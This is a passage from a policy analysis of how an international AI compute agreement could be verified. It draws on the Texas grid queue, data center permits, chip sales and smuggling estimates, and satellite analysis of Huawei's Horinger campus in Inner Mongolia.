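Texas is the most striking example of requests for power far exceeding construction. Large customers were requesting 63 GW at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW in November 2025 from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By June 2026 the total was about 474 GW, and ERCOT (2026) estimated that data centers accounted for around 90% of it. The grid's record peak demand, set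 in August 2023, is 85.5 GW.

Very little of this demand exists yet. In March 2026, requests stood at about 410 GW, according to *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an independent compilation of ERCOT's reports. ERCOT had approved 9,042 MW to draw power and had observed 3,883 MW in operation, or 0.9% of the requests. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) explains that the operating figure is the sum of the highest consumption recorded for each project, so it reflects electricity actually used rather than requested.

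The other 99% isn't necessarily fake, since many developers want power only in 2028 or later. However, ERCOT could not come close to connecting the full amount soon. Billo (2026), in *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update*, told ERCOT's board that about 3.9 GW of large loads should start drawing power in the last quarter of 2026. At that pace, connecting the 438 GW then in the queue would take 28 years.

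Some of the requests are duplicates. A developer that doesn't know where it can get power soonest may apply in several places and build in only one. Other requests come from landowners and new firms that have no customer, financing or equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the Texas requests as "phantom" demand, but their method is proprietary, so outsiders can't check the number. Even the remaining 100 GW or so would more than double the state's record peak demand.

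Texas has tried to filter out the weakest projects through a law, Senate Bill 6, that requires developers to show that they control the land and to pay at least $100,000 for a grid study. Knuhtsen and colleagues say speculative filings then began to slow, and ERCOT reported a small drop in the queue in early 2026 after some cancellations. But by June the queue had grown by more than 60 GW. A state forecasting rule may work better. After 2026, it will depend on whether a large customer has signed a qualifying interconnection agreement, according to ERCOT (2026).

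Official forecasts can repeat the exaggeration. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* reports that ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April 2026 had peak demand reaching 368 GW in 2032, more than four times the record, including over 250 GW from large projects. If Chinese planners took this literally, they would greatly overestimate how fast American computing power could grow. A commitment conditional on grid connection requests could also take effect because of data centers that nobody was going to build.

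### How many projects run late

Developers also miss deadlines on sites they do build. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* says the Financial Times reported on April 16, 2026 that almost 40% of American data center projects were at risk of falling behind schedule. The figure came from SynMax's satellite analysis of projects due in 2026, including some for Microsoft and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that these projects looked likely to miss their deadlines by more than three months, but that the companies denied being behind.

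Another widely repeated claim, based on data from the analytics firm Sightline Climate, was that half of the capacity due in 2026 would be late or canceled. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that Sightline had found no sign of construction for up to 11 GW of the capacity announced for 2026. By April, the firm counted about 12 GW due in the United States that year, with only about 5 GW under construction.

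Knuhtsen and colleagues reject this claim. They say that the two biggest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW, and that most of the supposedly late projects were press releases with no realistic chance of opening in 2026. Their forecast for data centers that large cloud companies build for themselves had changed by only about 1% in six months. A stable forecast may still be wrong, and SemiAnalysis competes with the firms it criticizes. But the argument about press releases is convincing, though it doesn't refute SynMax, which looked for slow progress in satellite images.

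The cloud company Nebius's data center project in New Jersey fell behind schedule. In March 2025, the site's developer promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis judged from the chillers in its satellite images that the first 25 MW arrived around October and the full 50 MW in January or February 2026, which was still very fast for the industry. Cleanview reports that Nebius has since struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant at the site, and that seven of nine planned deliveries of computing capacity to Microsoft depend on the plant.

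Ordinary delays would make an agreement to slow down harder to verify. If China promised to pause construction and a site then fell six months behind, American analysts would have trouble telling a deliberate pause from a delay caused by a shortage of electrical transformers.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

In the best-known case, outsiders compared a permit with what xAI had installed at Colossus, its first large site in Memphis. In May 2025 the local utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW from the grid and had asked for another 150 MW.

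xAI did not wait for the grid. It brought in gas turbines, and FAS writes that in 2024 the company was offered permits for 15 temporary ones. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, arranged a flight over the site. The photographs showed 35 turbines. Someone who relied on the number in the permits would have missed more than half of the turbines.

After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. In July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 19 shows 12 turbines, which FAS takes as a sign that the company was staying within its limit.

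FAS calls the 35 turbines a clear violation of xAI's permits. The law center argued that xAI had no air permit for any of them, while the county health department said portable turbines needed none if they stayed in one place for less than a year. Photographs could show how many turbines there were, but not whether the temporary ones needed a permit. Two states would need to agree on how to treat cases like this before they started counting each other's equipment.

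The drop from 35 turbines to 12 in Memphis would also have misled a monitor who watched only that site about the company as a whole, because xAI was adding turbines in Mississippi for Colossus 2 at the same time. Cleanview later commissioned satellite images, which showed nearly 60 turbines at the two sites, with a combined capacity of 1.5 GW.

A suspicious local group found the turbines by paying for a flight. A foreign government could have counted them in a purchased satellite image, but it would have had more difficulty learning how many xAI was allowed to have if the permits had been secret.

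### Hidden owners and private power plants

A permit does not always name the company that will use the site. For one New Mexico project, Acoma, LLC filed the air permit applications and Green Chile Ventures signed the pipeline agreement. Knuhtsen and colleagues could say only that Green Chile was probably an Oracle subsidiary. Developers also commonly ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, so residents might not learn who is behind a project until shortly before the vote on it.

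Competitors also lack precise information about each other's data centers. In *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers*, Yglesias (2026) asked someone who works on data center deals at a major technology company why basic numbers were so hard to find. The person said that companies treat some of the information as trade secrets, and that the person's own team knew only roughly what its rivals were doing.

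Yglesias wanted to find out how many data centers Americans built in 2025 but couldn't. Federal regulators have no real category for data centers. Two data centers in Virginia that belong to the same company are separated by a Greek restaurant and a concrete-coating business. Amazon's much larger New Carlisle site consists of several buildings, some of them farther apart than the Virginia pair. A treaty that limited each site would need a rule for whether the Virginia pair counted as one site or two.

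Behind-the-meter power removes another source of information, because a site that generates all its own electricity needs no grid connection. Better Data Center Project has identified 177 GW of planned gas plants dedicated to data centers. Like the Texas queue, this total consists mostly of plans. Cleanview found that developers had completed only four behind-the-meter data centers in the previous 18 months, totaling 2 GW. It expects 3 GW by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW a year later, at most about 7% of the 177 GW.

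Some of the largest announced data centers show little sign of construction. Fermi America describes its Project Matador in Texas as under construction on its website, but Cleanview's satellite images showed no noticeable work for months. The company could not raise the money to build because it had no tenant.

Vantage Data Centers has run a site in Virginia on eight gas turbines since September 2025 because the local utility could not connect it for many years. Neighbors a few hundred feet away compare the noise to jet engines. An analyst who searched only grid records could miss the site, but would have a good chance of finding it by also reading air permits.

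### Texas asks for more information

In August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in ERCOT's queue. Developers who did not disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effect on local communities could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). As a result, ERCOT postponed its first combined study of large projects (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). In September, it prepared to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). State environmental regulators had also stopped reviewing data center permits but had resumed by mid-November (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

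The audit has so far informed the state more than the public. ERCOT wants to publish each project's electricity demand, water use and noise levels, but only six of the more than 400 projects had agreed by December 3, according to *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details* (Foxhall, 2026). Companies had to answer the government or risk losing their connection, but were evidently much less willing to make their answers public.

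To support an international agreement, a government that collects these data could share them with another government in confidence. The United States could, for example, give China a list of sites and their power demand, and China could compare the list with satellite images. Companies would probably object less to confidential sharing than to publication, though they might reasonably worry about leaks to Chinese competitors.

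### What China and the Gulf states publish

The United States has no national rule on what counties must put online, and Epoch AI finds that permit publication varies by local government. The United States still publishes more than the other countries with large AI building programs. Neither China nor the United Arab Emirates has a public grid connection queue like the one in Texas.

In the Gulf, outsiders depend heavily on announcements. In October 2024, Khazna gave unusually precise figures for its Ajman site, promising 20 halls of 5 MW each on 100,000 square meters. An American permit might contain the same details, but Khazna chose what to announce, and its later claim about the steelwork was premature. FAS could compare its images of Memphis with permits and the utility's figures, but for Ajman it had to rely on Khazna's press releases.

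American openness gives China an intelligence advantage because Chinese analysts can read public records about turbines in New Mexico, while American analysts have to work harder to learn about a power plant in Inner Mongolia. This advantage is limited because most requests in the Texas grid connection queue are poor evidence of what will be built, and permits rarely include the most sensitive facts, such as who uses which chips. A military data center on a government base could also avoid much of the local paperwork in either country.

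The same openness would make an American promise easier to believe. If the United States agreed to stop expanding its largest commercial sites, China could watch for new permit applications, and many Americans who dislike data centers would be watching too. State regulators cited about 7,155 public comments on the New Mexico power plant. A secret exception for a private company would have to go unnoticed by residents, environmental lawyers and rival firms. The Chinese government faces far fewer independent critics at home, so it would have to offer other evidence to make a similar promise equally credible.

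China publishes some useful documents. Its environmental law requires builders to assess many projects before construction, with a full report for those likely to do serious harm and a shorter form for others. Local authorities post many of these documents online. Large energy users also need an energy-conservation review, and some local governments publish the results. A review can give a site's location, owner and expected electricity use. The review of a nearby high-voltage substation can separately indicate the site's power supply.

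Procurement notices may reveal even more, because a tender can specify the equipment and the delivery date, which American building permits generally don't. Chinese buyers that spend state money must advertise many large purchases, and state telecom companies publish tenders for AI servers. But private companies have more freedom to buy without a public tender, and military buyers can keep their tenders secret, so these documents are least likely to cover the sites that a government would most want to hide.

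Beijing can also restrict access. In 2023, Chinese data providers cut off foreign users from parts of several corporate and academic databases. If a treaty relied on tenders and environmental reviews, China would have to promise to keep publishing them, and the United States would have to decide in advance how to respond if they disappeared.

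## Chip sales, customs data and ownership records

Beijing can take tenders and environmental reviews offline, but it has no control over the records of foreign suppliers. According to a teardown cited by Epoch AI, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025 used processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Researchers can therefore estimate how many AI chips the world has made, subtract those with known owners, and treat the remainder as a rough limit on how many chips anyone could be hiding.

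### Why outsiders can count chips at the source

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed them data. A packaging plant joins the two on a shared base. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that very few companies can do any of these steps. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates the packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in quantity, though a Chinese firm has started. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

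Analysts can check one supplier's records against another's. A million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips require two million logic dies and eight million stacks of HBM. If Nvidia left those chips out of its accounts, its orders would still appear in the records of TSMC and the memory makers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much logic, packaging and memory the leading chip designers use. Koopmanschap and Barten think that an agreement could rely on monitoring these few factories, or even shutting them down, and that nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today.

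A manufacturer's count of the parts it makes doesn't show who ends up with them, however, or keep them from restricted buyers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports that TSMC helped produce more than three million advanced dies for Chinese AI efforts, sometimes in violation of American rules. Huawei's 910C chip has two logic dies, so that would be enough for 1.5 million 910Cs if every die worked.

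### From revenue to a number of chips

AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes, so a million of them would be hard to hide in a company's accounts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database estimates Nvidia's sales mainly from its revenue:

Number of chips = revenue from a chip type / average price

Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware rose from $38.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 to $102.3 billion the year after. Epoch AI divides such totals among chip types using the company's remarks to investors, and takes prices from analysts and the press. The estimated number of chips sold depends on those prices. For example, $30 billion in revenue from one type would mean 750,000 chips at an average price of $40,000, but about 857,000, or 14% more, at $35,000.

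In most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for chip sales, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed its total shipments of two chip generations, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips.

Finding the owners takes more guesswork. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales according to each customer's estimated share of the company's data center revenue, rather than tracing individual chips to their buyers. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for roughly half of that revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how it splits among them. Epoch AI then compares the result with each customer's capital spending. The analysts' figure for Meta was about 11%, which would have meant that Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending fell in 2025, during an AI building boom. Epoch AI thought this unlikely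 and raised Meta's share to about 13%. That difference of two percentage points comes to roughly 130,000 H100e over the first three quarters of 2025.

The estimate for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is better supported. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 MW of capacity at the end of 2024. In 2025 it reported only megawatts, so Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from the power capacity. To check the result, Epoch AI calculated that those chips should have earned $4.93 billion at typical rental prices, which is close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. The match is reassuring, although Epoch AI had to assume the prices and how much of the time the chips were rented.

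Customs records can show which country the hardware went to. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page estimates from customs data and domestic production that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. But the trade-data site World Trade Atlas warns that customs codes cannot separate AI chips from ordinary processors and personal computers. The Federal Reserve (2026) also tracks AI-related imports, but its staff treated the Chinese figures in a comparison of countries' computing clusters as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque.

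### The balance at the end of 2025

Koopmanschap and Barten combined Epoch AI's totals into a simple balance. They call the units chips, but the figures match Epoch AI's estimates of H100e sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI attributes 71% of the world total at that date, about 14.3 million H100e, to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Adding 550,000 for xAI and 852,000 for CoreWeave gives the 15.7 million in the second row.

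| Entry | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Sold by the end of 2025 | 20.2 |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 |
| Remainder | 4.5 |
| Part of the remainder attributed to Chinese customers | 1.12 |
| Part of the remainder with other or unknown owners | 3.36 |

Taken literally, the last row leaves room for a hidden cluster with more than twice the compute of Colossus 2. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million H100e, which they use as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They may well be right, because the last row includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by national governments, and Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025. But the million figure is a judgment, and nobody has published the tracing that would support it.

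The limit is also very sensitive to errors. If the traced stock is really 5% smaller, another 785,000 H100e have no known owner, which is more than half the compute of Colossus 2. Errors in the estimate for Google's own TPU chips matter less. Epoch AI puts their compute at between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100e but assigned all of them to Google, so a mistake would change the chips sold and the chips traced by the same amount, leaving the remainder unchanged. Mistakes in customers' shares of Nvidia's sales are more serious because they move chips from one row to another.

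The balance omits some chips because Epoch AI tracks only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and does not count Nvidia's unsold or undelivered stock, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

Ownership figures don't show how a known owner uses its chips. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). If the American government had secretly asked Google to set aside 100,000 of them for a military project, every number in the table would be the same. The balance only limits how many chips an unknown buyer could have accumulated, so it offers China little protection against a covert project inside a large American company.

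The numbers have grown quickly since then. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, more than all five designers had sold by the end of 2025. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs worth another 2 million in the third quarter. Nvidia's chips alone would bring the world total to about 43 million. If outsiders could still trace 78% of that total, the remainder would be 9.6 million, and a 5% error in the traced stock would be about 1.7 million, more than all of Colossus 2. To keep the limit at the same number of chips, researchers would have to trace a larger share every year.

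### Known owners, unknown addresses

An inspector can know that Microsoft bought a chip without knowing which building it is in. Epoch AI could name the owner of 78% of the compute sold by the end of 2025, but its data center database covered only about 15% of the world's capacity in November 2025. That share rose to 44% in September 2026, across 86 sites, and has since reached 46%. Given Epoch AI's wide margin of error, the database may still lack locations for anywhere from 20% to 70% of the world's AI compute.

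Epoch AI tripled the share of the world's AI capacity it had located in 13 months, even though that capacity was growing about 2.6-fold a year. It relied mostly on public sources, and an intelligence agency could presumably locate more. But progress will probably get harder because many of the sites still to be found are small.

The located share and the ownership figures are not independent. Epoch AI often infers which chips are at a site from its estimates of what the owner has bought. For xAI, it instead infers the company's holdings from its data centers. If the two databases agree about a company, that may be because the figures in one came from the other.

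Many chips that have been sold are not yet in a working data center. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, assuming that it takes three months to get a chip running. The other 4 million would have been in transit, in storage or in unfinished buildings, where cooling and power use could not reveal them. A state accused of hiding chips could plausibly reply that the chips were waiting for a building. Tracking devices on the chips might resolve the dispute, but only if both states accepted the devices.

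### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

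Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first starts from public allegations that smugglers diverted chips from legitimate supply chains. These allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100e, most of it from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, though the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China. In the other, according to Bloomberg, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it.

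Epoch AI's central guess is that 25% of smuggling comes to light, with a range of 10% to 80%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing the alleged total by 25% would give more than 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate is lower, at 530,000, largely because it allows for allegations that are false or exaggerated and for chips that never arrived.

The second method counts vendors inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters found roughly 70 to 100 vendors in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

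| Estimate | Starting point | Median H100e by the end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, diversion | Indictments and press investigations | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale | Number of vendors and their sales | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Both methods, with more weight on diversion | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | Projection from an earlier estimate for 2024 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

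The agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it looks because two of the estimates draw on the same earlier paper. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, projected its figure from that estimate, and Epoch AI used parts of the paper's method for its resale estimate. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, both later estimates would be affected.

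Trade statistics provide separate evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a smuggler has good reason to mislead Malaysian customs and less reason to mislead Chinese customs. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. But the gap doesn't prove smuggling, because countries often record the same shipment differently and the servers may not all be AI servers.

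Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled chips did not come from Nvidia's largest customers, so they would be in the last row of the balance, among the 3.36 million H100e with other or unknown owners. Counting 660,000 of these as China's would raise China's total to 1.78 million, about 9% of the world's stock instead of 5.5%. That is close to the 10% that Epoch AI estimated from customs data, though the two figures may not cover the same period.

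An agreement would have to allow for leaks on this scale. The smugglers evaded American controls despite criminal penalties, often moving the chips in small lots. One vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. It is unclear how many of these chips a government could gather into one secret project, but ownership records alone would not rule out a large one.

### Computing power rented abroad

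A Chinese company can also rent advanced chips in data centers outside China. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, is one of Oracle's AI cloud customers, according to Epoch AI. The ownership balance counts the chips ByteDance rents as Oracle's, and the smuggling estimates leave them out. There is no comparably detailed public estimate of how much compute Chinese firms rent this way.

American developers rent most of their chips as well. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies, so a list of chip owners would largely omit two of the world's leading AI developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of what five leading developers use, whoever owns the hardware. A model's nationality is also a poor guide to where it runs. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that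 American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. The popularity of a Chinese model is therefore weak evidence of a large stock of chips in China.

American export controls generally allowed remote use of advanced AI chips until late 2026. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The US government should learn more from license applications about who is renting what, but the public and other governments may learn much less. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for broader measures, such as requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

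The rule may not last in its present form. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects something in between. If Washington traded the rule away, it would also lose the information that comes with the licenses.

Two governments that wanted to cap each other's compute would have to decide which country's total should include rented chips. A Singaporean company might own American chips in a Malaysian data center and rent them to a firm in Beijing. If the agreement counted chips by location, China could stay under its limit by renting abroad. If it counted them by user, each side would need customer records that cloud companies now keep confidential.

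### Chips made in China

China's own chip industry makes chip counts based on sales and customs records less reliable. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, is not listed on a stock exchange and doesn't report its chip sales as Nvidia does. A chip made in China for a Chinese buyer never crosses a border, so it leaves no customs record. The count also omits China's smaller chip designers.

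Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, in line with a Wall Street Journal report of the company's expectations. Because the chips are relatively weak, the 2026 output is equivalent to only 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. That is still large for China, since it would add almost 80% to the 1.12 million H100e in the balance.

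Epoch AI reached the 2026 figure by estimating how much memory Huawei could obtain from each source:

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from the Chinese firm CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

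Half of these chips don't use HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of memory common in phones and laptops. An analyst who tracked only HBM, supposedly one of the industry's choke points, would miss those 750,000 chips. ASML's monopoly also hasn't stopped the Chinese manufacturer SMIC from making Huawei's newer logic dies, which it does with older lithography machines at about half the transistor density TSMC can achieve.

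About a third of the 2026 chips use foreign memory, so foreign suppliers' records still help with those. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of its stockpile this year. After that, outsiders will depend much more on information about SMIC and CXMT. If Huawei made 30% more chips than Epoch AI estimates, the extra 264,000 H100e would be about three times what Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page lists for the company's campus in Inner Mongolia.

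For now, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many AI chips China could make without outsiders knowing. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and only 11 times as much in 2028. As China makes more of its own memory, an accurate count would increasingly require production records from Chinese factories, which Beijing would have to agree to share.

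## A test case in China: Huawei's Horinger campus

Outsiders without factory records can still photograph the buildings where Chinese chips end up. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye used satellite images and public documents to estimate the compute at Huawei's campus in the Horinger New Area, near Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. An American monitor would have to use much the same methods if China refused inspections.

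The campus was easy to find. Huawei held a groundbreaking ceremony on October 8, 2023, and China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023) gave the location, the area (398 hectares) and the planned capacity of more than a million servers. Satellite images show that builders demolished villages to make room for three separate zones, called West, South and North.

### Which buildings count

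All three zones contain nearly identical three-story buildings, so an analyst who only counted buildings would have overestimated the campus's AI compute. An image from August 18, 2026 shows many cooling towers and chillers on two roofs in the South zone. In the North zone, one building had three cooling towers and several small chillers, and another had no visible cooling. This equipment had not changed for at least six months. Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone probably doesn't house powerful AI chips because it has so little cooling, and they left it out.

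Dismissing the North zone's buildings was reasonable, but that judgment might not stay true, because Huawei could add cooling towers there, as it did at Building 4 in the South zone. Epoch AI judged Building 4 structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, which Huawei had added by March 2026. Outsiders would probably see new towers in the North zone if they kept buying images of buildings they had already dismissed.

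Two buildings remained in the South zone and two in the West. Cottier and Bye estimated from the cooling equipment that these four buildings have a combined IT power of 286 MW. If Epoch AI's usual margin of error applies to the total, the true figure is probably between about 204 and 400 MW.

### Vapor, fans and snow

Cottier and Bye first checked that the four buildings looked finished, with cooling, generators and car parks in place and no construction under way. They then looked for heat and movement.

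A still satellite image can show that fans are turning because many satellite cameras record different colors at slightly different moments. The blades move between exposures and leave colored "ghosts" in the combined image. Epoch AI found these ghosts at Building 1 in June 2025, Building 4 in May 2026 and Building 5 in August 2026. On March 5, 2026, it also saw what looked like water vapor above some of Building 1's cooling towers. Building 4 had no visible vapor that day and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI waited until May to count it as operational.

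Vapor is stronger evidence than a turning fan that computers are running, because a plume needs warm water, while a fan can be tested with the computers off. But vapor is easier to see in cold, damp air, so its absence from a summer image would be weak evidence that the computers were idle. The March comparison was fairer because both buildings were in the same weather.

Neither sign shows how heavily the computers are being used, but snow might help with that. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, notes that some chillers at an Alibaba data center in Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing, appeared to have snow in their fan openings in an image from December 2025. This suggests that they were idle while others blew out enough warm air to melt the snow. An analyst could count the clear openings to estimate how much of the cooling was on, but this would be only a rough guide to the computers'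 load, because operators keep spare chillers and need less cooling in winter.

The fourth building at Horinger, Building 2, had shown no sign of operation by November. The local government announced in September that it had completed an acceptance filing for the building. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers and expects the building to open in December.

### From megawatts to 81,000 H100 equivalents

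To account for empty racks, Epoch AI multiplied the buildings' capacity by about 76%, the reported occupancy rate for racks across the whole Horinger New Area. This reduces the total from 286 MW to 216 MW, of which 170 MW is in the three running buildings.

Cottier and Bye then estimated which chips use that power from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming that chips go into use four months after they are sold. Building 1 was running by June 2025, so its chips would have been sold by about February, and the estimate for that building was a mix of Huawei's Ascend 910C and the older 910B. For the later buildings, the same method gave only 910Cs. The three buildings would hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or one chip for every 1.5 kW of IT power.

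Huawei's disclosures imply that a 910C has 0.76 times the performance of an H100. The total comes to 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye put the campus at 7% of the size of Colossus 2, but that figure has since fallen to 5.5% because Colossus 2 has grown.

The images showed the cooling equipment and provided most of the dates. The speed of the 910C came from Huawei's documents, which also state that the campus has "hypernode" servers, designed by Huawei mainly for training and running large models. The occupancy rate is public but not specific to Huawei's buildings. The choice of chips depends on the four-month lag, which is an assumption.

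Each of these inputs can be changed separately to see how much the answer depends on it:

| Change to the assumptions | Compute in the three running buildings (H100e) |
|---|---|
| None | 81,000 |
| Every rack is full | 107,000 |
| Half the racks are empty | 53,000 |
| IT power is lower by a factor of 1.4 | 58,000 |
| IT power is higher by a factor of 1.4 | 113,000 |
| The chips are Nvidia H20s, as at Zhangbei | 32,000 |
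| The chips give as much compute per megawatt as those at Abilene | 210,000 |

The H20 is a slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Alibaba's Zhangbei site has 169 MW of IT power, almost exactly as much as Horinger's running buildings, but Epoch AI estimates that its H20s provide only 32,000 H100e. The last row is unlikely at Horinger, because Huawei wants to promote its own chips and would have to obtain smuggled ones to match Abilene. Even then, the campus would have only a seventh of the compute of Colossus 2. The conclusion that Horinger is far behind is therefore much more certain than the figure of 81,000, which is too imprecise to show whether the campus would be above or below a limit of 100,000.

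Epoch AI's timeline attributes 83 MW to Building 5 but only 42 to 46 MW to each of the other three buildings, although all four look alike from outside. If Building 5's extra cooling were spare capacity and the building used about as much power as Building 4, the running total would fall to roughly 63,000 H100e.

Cottier and Bye checked their result against Huawei's output. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and Horinger would need about 11% of them. Huawei therefore had enough chips, but it would also have had enough if Horinger needed twice as many. The check also isn't independent, because Cottier and Bye had already used the sales estimates to choose the chip type.

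An estimate could realistically get the chip type wrong even when Huawei is known to run the site. According to its *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's campus in Wuhu, in eastern China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e on November 6, 2026. The estimated power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI had assumed that the campus held about 100,000 910Cs but now lists a mix of four chips, including 83,600 H20s.

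Newer chips don't necessarily provide more compute per megawatt, either. Epoch AI expects Horinger's Building 6 to open in early 2028 with Ascend 950DT chips, adding 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e. That is over 40% less compute per megawatt than the four existing buildings provide.

### The search for larger Chinese sites

Cottier and Bye also searched China's major data center hubs and reviewed several of the largest candidates in depth. They found that only Wuhu and Bayin Ulanqab, which belongs to the data center company VNET, were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. In Epoch AI's own database, however, Wuhu has a third less compute than Horinger after the November revision. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists that site at 123,000 H100e and 221 MW, about 50% more compute than Horinger.

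The evidence for Bayin Ulanqab is weaker. Epoch AI dated the opening of each building there to three months after it looked structurally complete, rather than by spotting vapor or moving fans. It lists ByteDance as the chips' owner only speculatively, and it listed VNET until October 30. It also assumes the site uses 910C chips, but estimates about 15% more compute per megawatt there than in Horinger's 910C-only buildings. At Bayin Ulanqab's ratio, Horinger's total would rise to about 95,000 H100e.

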